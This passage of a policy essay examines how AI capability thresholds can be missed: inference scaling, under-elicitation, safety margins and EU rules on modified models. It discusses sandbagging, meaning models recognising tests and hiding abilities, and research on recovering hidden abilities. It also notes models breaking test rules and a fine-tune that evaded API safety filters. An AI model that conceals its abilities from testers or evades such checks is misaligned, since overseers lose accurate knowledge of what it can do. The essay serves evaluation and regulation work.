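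The models could submit several answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker gets such feedback from the target, but a novice following a model's advice in a laboratory may learn of a mistake only after weeks of work, if at all. Gains measured with feedback are therefore more relevant to cyber thresholds than to biological ones.

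The largest increases have come in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that they can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. No model with a budget of less than 30 million tokens took over one simulated network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI used the 2.5 million limit in its regular tracking partly because, without that limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate their time horizons.

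A larger token budget matters most for long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need for the task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A test with a fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the capability threshold were a 20% success rate, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, without any change to its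 weights or tools.

Such budgets are affordable. Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive because testers need many attempts at many tasks, but an attacker may need only one success.

Newer models also gain more than older ones from extra tokens. Older models tended to lose track of long tasks or repeat themselves, so extra tokens helped them little. Newer models are better at planning and correcting their own work, so they can make better use of a long uninterrupted run. For much the same reason, they seem to gain less from elaborate scaffolding, which plans and corrects for them.

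Extra computation does not always add much. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work and still has approaches it hasn't tried.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A threshold based on training compute will miss some capable models if users can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute for inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), produced as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how far this is possible. MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and that plan depends heavily on how much inference can make up for training.

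On a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%. The best models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that matching a model's performance with a tenth of the training compute usually takes about 25 times as much inference compute.

Using more tokens can only partly make up for less training compute. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. A small model can therefore catch up with one that is somewhat larger, but it probably can't match one trained with a thousand times as much compute. On the hardest tests, the larger model also usually gained more from each extra token. For example, the larger of the two gpt-oss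 models gained about five times as much per token on a test of scientific programming.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given score on one index of general ability falls about 73-fold a year. Much of that fall comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer or cheaper tokens, so the cost of running an old model falls more slowly. Still, someone who can't afford to run an open-weight model for a billion tokens on the day of its release may be able to a year or two later.

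### Which thresholds are most exposed

Compute thresholds are the most likely to miss improvements after release, because tools, scaffolding, repeated attempts and more time on a task add nothing to a model's training compute, and fine-tuning usually adds very little. A regulator could allow for this by lowering the threshold. If it expected improvements to be typically worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and wanted to cover every model that could match an unimproved 10^25 FLOP model, it would set the threshold at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It would then have to deal with many more models, most of them harmless.

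A separate threshold for post-training would catch only the largest efforts. MIRI's proposal sets one at 10^23 FLOP, and the Princeton team's experiment used about one seven-thousandth of that. An attacker who spent $1 million at the same price per chip-hour could use up to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would exceed the threshold, but OpenAI's tests suggest that the attacker might gain less from it.

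A finding that a model is below a fixed-ability threshold can be correct at release and become wrong later. This is most likely for hacking and software tasks, where models can check their own work and make good use of a lot of computation. It seems less likely for abilities that depend mainly on what a model knows, unless someone adds a search tool or specialist training data. If the threshold specifies the tools and the number of tokens, the finding will stay correct, but it will be less useful for judging what the model can do for someone who ignores those limits.

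Improvements made after release affect frontier-relative thresholds less, because a technique that improves every model equally leaves their ranking unchanged. An older model may even fall further behind as it improves, since newer models gain more from extra inference compute. The ranking can still change when a setup suits one company's models better than another's, so a regulator should compare each model in the setup that suits it best.

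Under any kind of threshold, open-weight models are more likely than hosted ones to cross it after release, because a provider that keeps the weights private can limit fine-tuning and token use. It can't stop customers from writing their own scaffolding, though.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for later improvements. Measurements since then suggest that one margin won't suit every threshold. A few points might be enough for a well-trained model's knowledge of medicine. For hacking, a margin based on tests with 2 million tokens would have to cover a possible rise from 5% to 30%. It would be better to run the tests with 50 million tokens, because the margin could then be smaller and cover only improvements that testers couldn't have tried.

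## How much release-day tests miss

A developer may have to revise its finding that a model is below a threshold even when nobody has changed the model or added anything to it. A better test can show that the model could do something dangerous all along. In that case the finding was wrong from the start, whereas a model that improves after release may really have been below the threshold at first.

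One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the better test supplied the ability or only brought it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it provides the capability itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Their definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. A regulator should probably count those abilities if fine-tuning on a few examples is enough to bring them out, because a few examples can't teach a model much biology or programming that it didn't already know.

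On this definition, one success shows that a model has an ability, but repeated failures can't prove that it lacks the ability, because an untried prompt might work better. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore describes a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound, and argues that providers should publish their results as such and disclose how they tested, so that other people know what the tests left out.

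### Why a test can underrate a model

The simplest cause is a poor prompt. Models can be sensitive to details that seem irrelevant. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

Tests also miss capabilities when testers have too little time or money. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to emerge, and few testers now get that long. Limits on inference compute also hide capabilities. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon in hacking rose sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, so the lower limit was hiding roughly 13 months of progress.

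Bigger budgets eventually waste money on tokens that achieve nothing. AISI discusses a measure that could help set a sensible limit. It comes from the security company Irregular and divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20 and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average, which many criminals could afford. But a tester who made only five attempts would have a 77% chance of seeing no successes, and might record that the model can't do the task.

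Test software also breaks, which usually lowers scores. A tool may fail to load, or an automatic grader may reject a correct answer because of its format. Some errors raise scores instead. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a sequence of characters hidden in a simulated network, and it could get a score it doesn't deserve by breaking the test's rules. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to catch such cheating, and in July 2026 it knew of no cases it had missed in its published results.

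Testers can easily mistake refusals for inability. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 200 biology questions and answers 90 of the other 120 correctly. A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers gives it 45%. But if it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, anyone who finds a way around the refusals has a model that scores 75%.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that leading models already have many of the skills this requires, such as noticing an evaluation and imitating a weaker model. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example with training meant to remove a dangerous ability that only hides it. If a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks but recognised a quarter of them as tests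 and failed those, it would score 45%.

It is hard to measure how often models notice that they are being tested. Testers can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Models also sometimes mistake real systems for part of a simulation, as Anthropic's did in 2026. The number of remarks about testing is therefore only a rough guide to how far a model's scores can be trusted.

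### The retest of Claude Opus 4.5

One public benchmark offers a clear example of a large elicitation gap. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents under the same conditions. In late 2025 they tested Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and the model scored 42%.

About a week later, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better with a scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers spent three days checking and confirmed it. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list these scores and the cost of each run:

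| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | HAL Generalist Agent | 33% | $127 |
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42% | $169 |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 78% | $87 |
| Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42% | $332 |

Even 78% was too low, because the automatic grader had made mistakes. The researchers corrected them by hand and then declared the benchmark solved, as they note on the page for *CORE-Bench Hard*.

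Claude Code already existed when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so testers could have found this on the first day. The better run cost about half as much as the original, so a tight budget doesn't explain why they missed it. Someone who compared the original result with Opus 4.1's score in Claude Code would have concluded that the new model was no better.

Claude Code had given Opus 4.5 no such advantage on METR's tasks, so testers evidently can't assume that the best scaffold for one set of tasks will be best for another. They should try several, including the developer's own.

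Reproducing scientific papers isn't a dangerous ability in itself. But if a hacking test had the same fault and the threshold were 50%, a model far above the threshold would have appeared safely below it. Public retests of this kind are rare for dangerous abilities.

The same problem affects academic research. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how studies report what AI can do, says a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

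### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can measure how much a test missed. Researchers get around this by deliberately hiding one of a model's abilities and measuring how much of it testers can recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter programming model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the lost performance by fine-tuning the locked model without the password.

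In programming and mathematics, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a worked answer. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, and sometimes recovered abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

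The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the examples were often wrong, adding more did not bring performance up to its true level. This is a problem for tests of very advanced abilities, because human experts may not be able to write good examples of work they can't do themselves. Reinforcement learning often helped when the researchers could recognise a good answer but not supply one. It should suit tests of hacking better than tests of biology, because testers can check hacking results much faster.

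*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) later compared more methods, using password-locked models and models with a stronger lock called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing whenever it starts on a forbidden subject. Prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in these tests, but "activation steering", which changes a model's internal state while it runs, could not. In programming, only fine-tuning worked. These results are as described by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), who set out to show that a different kind of steering does work.

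Le and colleagues compared a model's internal state when it was hiding an ability with its state when it was trying. At each layer of the model, they found the direction in which the two states differed most on average, then made this edit:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t\*v

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state, v is the direction (with length one), and h · v is the state's position along that direction. The edit replaces this position with t\*, the position when the model is trying.

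In one small model, the state's position was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed poor until the researchers moved the state about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. This would explain why weaker nudges had failed.

Le and colleagues measured success as the share of hidden performance they recovered. For example, if a model scores 25% when locked and 85% when unlocked, an edit that brings it to 79% has recovered 54 of the 60 missing points, or 90%. Their method recovered between 94% and 101% on eleven password-locked models, as much as fine-tuning did. It recovered 99%, 94% and 44% on three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but it failed on circuit-broken models.

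The method needs examples of the same model both hiding an ability and trying to use it. The researchers could get both because they had built the lock, but a tester who merely suspects that a model is holding back may have no examples of it trying. A direction found for one kind of lock also didn't work on another kind.

In a related study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models to answer questions wrongly and looked for the internal components whose connections to their usual group weakened most. Switching off a small share of these components recovered more of the lost performance than switching off random ones. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

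### Testers who don't know which models are hiding something

In those experiments, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied testers who didn't know whether a model had one. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed under certain conditions, and the other three were ordinary models with odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two that underperformed.

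After up to 160 hours, the testers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three ordinary ones as underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Training on one correct answer to a test question restored every underperforming model to its full ability. But it also improved some of the ordinary models, so the testers couldn't take an improvement as proof that a model had been hiding its ability.

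People deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold need to know what it can do. They don't have to decide whether a low score came from a bad prompt, a software fault or deliberate concealment. If a single example raises an ordinary model's score by ten points, the model can do more than the first test showed. Training before the final test is therefore useful even when nobody suspects concealment.

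These results may be too encouraging, though. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. Both underperforming models also came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Training on examples from other tests didn't remove the underperformance, so testers need a correct example of the specific task they are worried about. If that task is part of making a biological weapon, writing the example is dangerous, and testers may have to use a harmless substitute.

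### What the Code of Practice asks of testers

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. It mentions fine-tuning, better prompts, and changes to inference compute, scaffolding and tools. It also sets two minimum standards.

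The first is that testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios. A company worried about lone novices can meet this standard fairly easily, but professional attackers are harder to match. The Code's security rules describe outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Ten people working for three months would put in about 630 working days. Five testers working for 20 business days, the period the Code suggests for most tests, would put in 100. The testers have better access to the model, but they would probably need large compute budgets and fine-tuning to make up the difference.

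Under the second standard, tests must match the expected context of use. This includes the tools and scaffolding the company plans for the model. It also includes those that people already use with similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out that people will use them with the new model. A test of Opus 4.5 that left out Claude Code would have failed this standard.

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give testers enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the results. Signatories must also describe their elicitation methods in the Model Report, so the AI Office can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

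But the "state of the art" changes over time, and the company judges for itself whether it has met that standard. The Princeton researchers were experts using a scaffold made for the benchmark, and they would have had good reason to trust their test.

### How a margin changes a finding

Since even good tests miss things, Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and safeguards that might fail. The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the factors to consider, so a company that retests its old models can base its margin on how much earlier tests missed. Companies must give details of their margins in the Model Report, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margins should be.

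Suppose a company sets its threshold at solving 50% of 200 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 39%, 11 points below. When the company retested its last few models, their scores rose by six points on average. It expects tools it will add in the next few months to raise the score by another four points, and it allows three more for chance, since the standard error on a test of this size is about 3.4 points.

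| | First test | After three more weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 39% | 40% |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | 6 points | 2 points |
| Allowance for later improvement | 4 points | 4 points |
| Allowance for chance | 3 points | 3 points |
| The company acts at | 37% | 41% |
| Finding | Treat as crossed | Below |

After the first test, the company must treat the model as having crossed the threshold, although it solved only 39% of the tasks. The company then spends three more weeks trying fine-tuning, larger token budgets and different scaffolds, which raise the score to only 40%. That is good evidence that the first test missed little, so the company can reduce the allowance for under-elicitation. A rise to 48% would have shown that the allowance was needed.

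This kind of margin gives companies a reason to test carefully, because a company that tests better can use a smaller one. The incentive works only if the company has to justify the smaller margin to someone else. Otherwise it could use one just by claiming that its tests are excellent.

Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could build a similar buffer into compute thresholds, allowing for about a tenfold increase in equivalent pre-training compute from future post-training improvements. The same unit could express under-elicitation. If poor tests typically make a model look as if it had been trained with a third of its actual compute, and later improvements are worth a fourfold increase, the buffer would need to be twelvefold to cover both. A regulator can set such a buffer before anyone has trained the model, but the conversion from test scores to compute is rough.

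Companies' own policies have been vague about what release-day tests miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published policies on many criteria. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on explaining how they allow for post-training enhancements, and none scored above 50%. OpenAI scored 90% on matching attackers' elicitation abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but five companies scored zero.

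Eight of the twelve also scored 10% or less on setting thresholds in numbers. Many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. A promise to apply a margin means little in such a policy, because a company can't measure its distance from a threshold that has no number. The review covers only the written policies, and some companies may test more carefully than they promise. It also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

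### Acting without proof

Developers have sometimes adopted safeguards before knowing whether a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger security for the weights and measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models needed these protections. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

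Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, a level it defined as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the safeguards anyway.

Both companies have continued this approach, with variations. OpenAI put early controls on Astra, and Anthropic promised to publish sabotage reports whether or not a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

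Like drug approval, this approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its best feature is that it gives companies a reason to improve their tests. If a company must add safeguards unless tests show its model is below the threshold, weak tests lead to stronger safeguards.

A "can't rule it out" standard still leaves the company to decide how much doubt calls for precautions. Nobody can completely rule out an undiscovered ability, so companies must mean that they can't rule it out with some degree of confidence, and they rarely say what degree. If a company takes no precautions, an outsider can't easily tell whether it had strong evidence that the ability was absent or was willing to accept more doubt.

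A precautionary finding can also discourage further testing, because a company that has accepted the safeguards may see little reason to find out whether the model needed them. It should still find out, because it will want to know how close its next model is to the level above. OpenAI set a better example with Astra by going on to check its suspicion.

### If every frontier model counts as dangerous

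Critics can object that wide margins would soon put every advanced model above the threshold. Suppose five leading models score 31%, 35%, 38%, 44% and 52% on a test with a threshold of 50%. One model counts as having crossed with a margin of 5 points, three with 13 points, and all five with 20 points. A regulator could not then use the result to decide which models need attention first. Wide margins would also hurt users, because filters against biological weapons block some legitimate questions from students and scientists. Heim and Koessler recognise this problem with low compute thresholds, which burden companies whose models later turn out to be harmless.

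This is a good reason not to use one wide margin for every duty. A wide margin is reasonable for cheap or easily reversed duties, such as retesting a model or tightening its security. Keeping a model off the market costs much more, so a regulator should ask for stronger evidence first, unless the developer plans to publish the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* similarly argues that a provider should do its elicitation testing before release if it will have no control over the model afterwards, and should keep monitoring the model if it will.

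A precautionary finding should also have a review date. Without one, a company might keep unnecessary restrictions for years, or quietly drop them when they became inconvenient. A regulator could, for example, give the company three months to retest the model with better methods and then either confirm the finding or lift the restrictions. Regulators should also record models that have crossed a threshold separately from those a company is only treating as though they had, because otherwise people may come to see both labels as a formality.

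Sometimes, though, it may be correct to count every leading model as dangerous. A fixed-ability threshold doesn't move when models improve, so all new ones will eventually pass it, with or without a margin. The Code of Practice allows for this by requiring each signatory to define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached. Once all the leading models have passed the first tier, testers can spend less time on it and focus on the next, where they can still tell the models apart.

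## Which later changes call for a new determination, and who must make it

A finding that a model is below a threshold covers only that model. If a company tests a model in March and trains it further in June, someone has to decide whether the June version still counts as the model the company tested. If an outsider did the extra training, someone also has to decide whose model it now is.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, compare the question of whether a modified model is a new one to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every part. They think the question has no objective answer for AI models. Applying the AI Act still requires an answer, because the Act attaches duties to each model and its provider. Under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning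 a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes.

### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set one rule for the original provider and another for everyone else. Anything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's life, and so does work that others do on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers merge, compress and distil their models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

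A provider's update therefore never creates a new model, however large it is. The provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout the model's life, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. But a provider that has already notified the Commission about a model doesn't normally have to do so again after training it further.

### The one-third rule

Someone else who changes the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

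For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is 10^25:

| Change | Training compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffolding | None | 0% |
| A typical fine-tune | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1% |
| The one-third line | 10^25 FLOP | 33% |

The fine-tune would have to be about 33 times as large to reach the line. At the price per chip-hour that the Princeton team paid for its hacking experiments, the fine-tune would cost about $760,000, and one large enough to reach the line would cost about $25 million. Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so if the original provider trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider.

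A modifier whose change falls below the line normally has none of a provider's duties. If the change falls just above the line and the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessment, mitigation and reporting.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to change our 3 × 10^25 FLOP model. The firm is well below the usual cutoff if the original developer has disclosed its training compute, but the same work may make the firm a provider if the developer hasn't.

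The rule also seems to apply to each modifier separately. Three firms could improve an open-weight model in turn, each using 30% as much compute as the original training. Together they would nearly double the total compute used to train the model, but none of them would exceed the rule's threshold.

### What the April 2025 draft would have changed

Three months before the final guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* had proposed a one-third test for the original provider as well. It also measured the third differently, as a share of the legal threshold and not of the model's own training compute. The two versions agree for a model right at the threshold and diverge for larger ones:

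| Training compute of the original model | Line in the draft | Line in the final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

Under the final rule, a downstream firm can modify the largest of these models ten times as much as the smallest before it takes on any duties. This is a problem if the largest model is also the most dangerous.

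The difference for the original provider matters more for timing. If the provider of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model planned another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning six months after release, the AI Office would have presumed under the draft that this changed the systemic risk significantly and made a distinct model. The provider would have needed separate documentation and a separate risk assessment, and presumably would have had to notify the Commission again, perhaps before the extra training began. Under the final text, further development by the provider is "never a new model", as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) puts it, so the Commission may first learn of the change from the provider's updated report.

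The final guidelines improve on the draft in one respect, because they require companies to keep assessing risk whatever the size of an update. This fits the evidence that small amounts of training can matter. Under the draft, an update of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have produced only a new "version", which "may warrant" a new risk assessment, so a company could have tried to keep each update just below the threshold. But the final guidelines could have kept this duty and still required a new notice for very large updates.

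The single-life rule also affects older models, because the Commission applies their later compliance deadline of August 2027 to a model's whole life. A company that first sold a model in June 2025 could therefore retrain it heavily in 2026 and keep the later deadline. Under the draft's approach, the retrained model could have counted as a separate model put on the market after the rules began.

The AI Office's draft also covered models that cross the threshold when another firm trains them further. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second firm adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Under the draft, the second firm would have had a systemic-risk provider's duties if it knew, or should have known, how much compute the original training used. The final guidelines have no such provision. The second firm isn't a provider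 under the one-third rule, because it used only 22% of the original compute, and the first company did none of the extra training. It seems nobody has to notify the Commission, although the first company would have had to if it had done the same training itself.

### Four changes to one model

The rules are easiest to judge when applied to particular changes. In each case below, the original provider has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the change uses far less than a third of the original compute.

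| Change | Who could know what it added | Who must reassess the model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates its own model | The provider | The provider |
| A customer fine-tunes the model on the provider's servers | The customer, and the provider if it tests the result | Probably the provider |
| A stranger fine-tunes a downloaded copy | The stranger | Normally nobody, unless the provider learns of a worrying result |
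| An application company builds a new scaffold | The application company | Normally nobody, unless the provider learns of a worrying result |

**The provider's own update** is the simplest case. The provider chose the change, has the earlier test results and can test the new version before releasing it. If the change is material, the Code requires a full assessment first (see the section on decisions after release).

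**A customer's fine-tune** usually happens through an API, a connection that lets the customer's software use a model on the provider's machines. The customer sends training examples, and the provider's machines adjust the weights and store the result. The European Commission says in a footnote that control of a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes guidance that similarly considers who has operational control of the result. These factors point to the provider, even though the customer designed the change. If the provider counts as the modifier, the one-third rule doesn't apply, and the fine-tuned version is part of the provider's model.

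This is a sensible result, because the provider can test the new version and switch it off. But it may have many versions to test. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Inspecting the customers' training data isn't enough. The paper cites research in which a team fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to follow harmful instructions while evading both the checks on that data and the filters on questions and answers. A provider would do better to run a short automated test on every fine-tuned version and examine any that score much higher than the original.

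**A stranger's fine-tune** is harder to deal with. The provider may never hear of it, and the stranger has no duty under the one-third rule to test the result or tell anyone. Even the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, would use less than a third of the compute needed to train a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model. If someone publishes alarming results from a fine-tune, the provider may have to revise its report on the original model.

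The stranger might still become a provider under the Commission's broader test, since a fine-tune that uses little compute could make a significant difference to the model's capabilities. The guidelines leave room for this by calling the one-third figure indicative. The Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with using more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that relied on this answer would have little reason to expect a provider's duties after a fine-tune that used 1% of the original compute.

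**A new scaffold** can't cross any threshold that the Commission sets in FLOP. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count scaffolding, tools or better prompts as modifying the underlying model, though they accept that these can improve its performance. The application company may instead be the provider of an AI *system*, a product built around a model. But according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, changes to a system have no legal implications in principle, except for "high-risk" systems, such as those for border control. Most duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027 or later. A company that sold a much better hacking agent might therefore have no duty to check whether its scaffold had taken the model over a capability threshold.

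Some companies already classify themselves this way. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build AI agents. The platform connects other companies' models to data and chains prompts together, but it doesn't alter the models. After taking legal advice, Unique AI concluded that it was not modifying the models and that the duties for them stayed with their providers. That seems right under the current rules, but a company with a dangerous scaffold could use the same argument. There is no sign that Unique AI's own agents are dangerous.

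### Why the Commission chose a compute test

With a compute test, a firm can know before it begins whether it will become a provider. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the compute criterion for general-purpose models on similar grounds, saying companies should find it fairly easy to apply.

The Commission also wanted to spare the many firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third line now, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. It set the line in proportion to the original training compute to treat modifiers of small and large models equally. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text takes about ten times as much compute, so a fixed line would apply to modifiers of large models after training on much less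 text.

That is a good reason to adjust the line for the number of parameters, but total training compute also depends on how much text the original provider used. If two models are the same size, but one was trained on 5 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, the same fine-tune requires equal compute on both, yet the second model's line is three times as high.

The Commission's most important reason is that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Commission's own outside experts, Pacchiardi and colleagues, give some reason to doubt this. They knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and were sceptical that anyone would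 develop one soon.

Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, make a related complaint that some changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks without much compute, and that downstream firms may struggle to estimate the original model's training compute. They don't measure any such changes, but Davidson and colleagues collected examples of large gains from fine-tuning with little compute, which support the first point. Such fine-tuning doesn't always have a large effect, since OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss and couldn't make the model much better at hacking.

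The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule in 2026, though it has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it. The problem has become more pressing as agents spread. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that companies need to anticipate which changes will bring new obligations, and that this is especially difficult for general-purpose and agentic systems because their intended purpose can be harder to identify.

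### Comparing behaviour instead of compute

A regulator could ask how much the change alters the model's behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure this, but leave policymakers to decide how large the difference must be for the model to count as new.

Their preferred method scores both versions on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

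Here the a's are the original model's scores and the b's are the altered model's. If an update raises one score by 0.6 and lowers another by 0.2, the distance is 0.8. One advantage of this measure is that small updates add up unless later ones reverse earlier ones. If the limit is 1 and two updates each raise the same score by 0.6, both would pass if testers compared each version with the one before. But the second version is 1.2 away from the original, so it would count as new when compared with that.

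The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each version has an average 80% chance of choosing the right answer from four options. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree about 65% of the time. If the two versions agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 means they always choose the same answer, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

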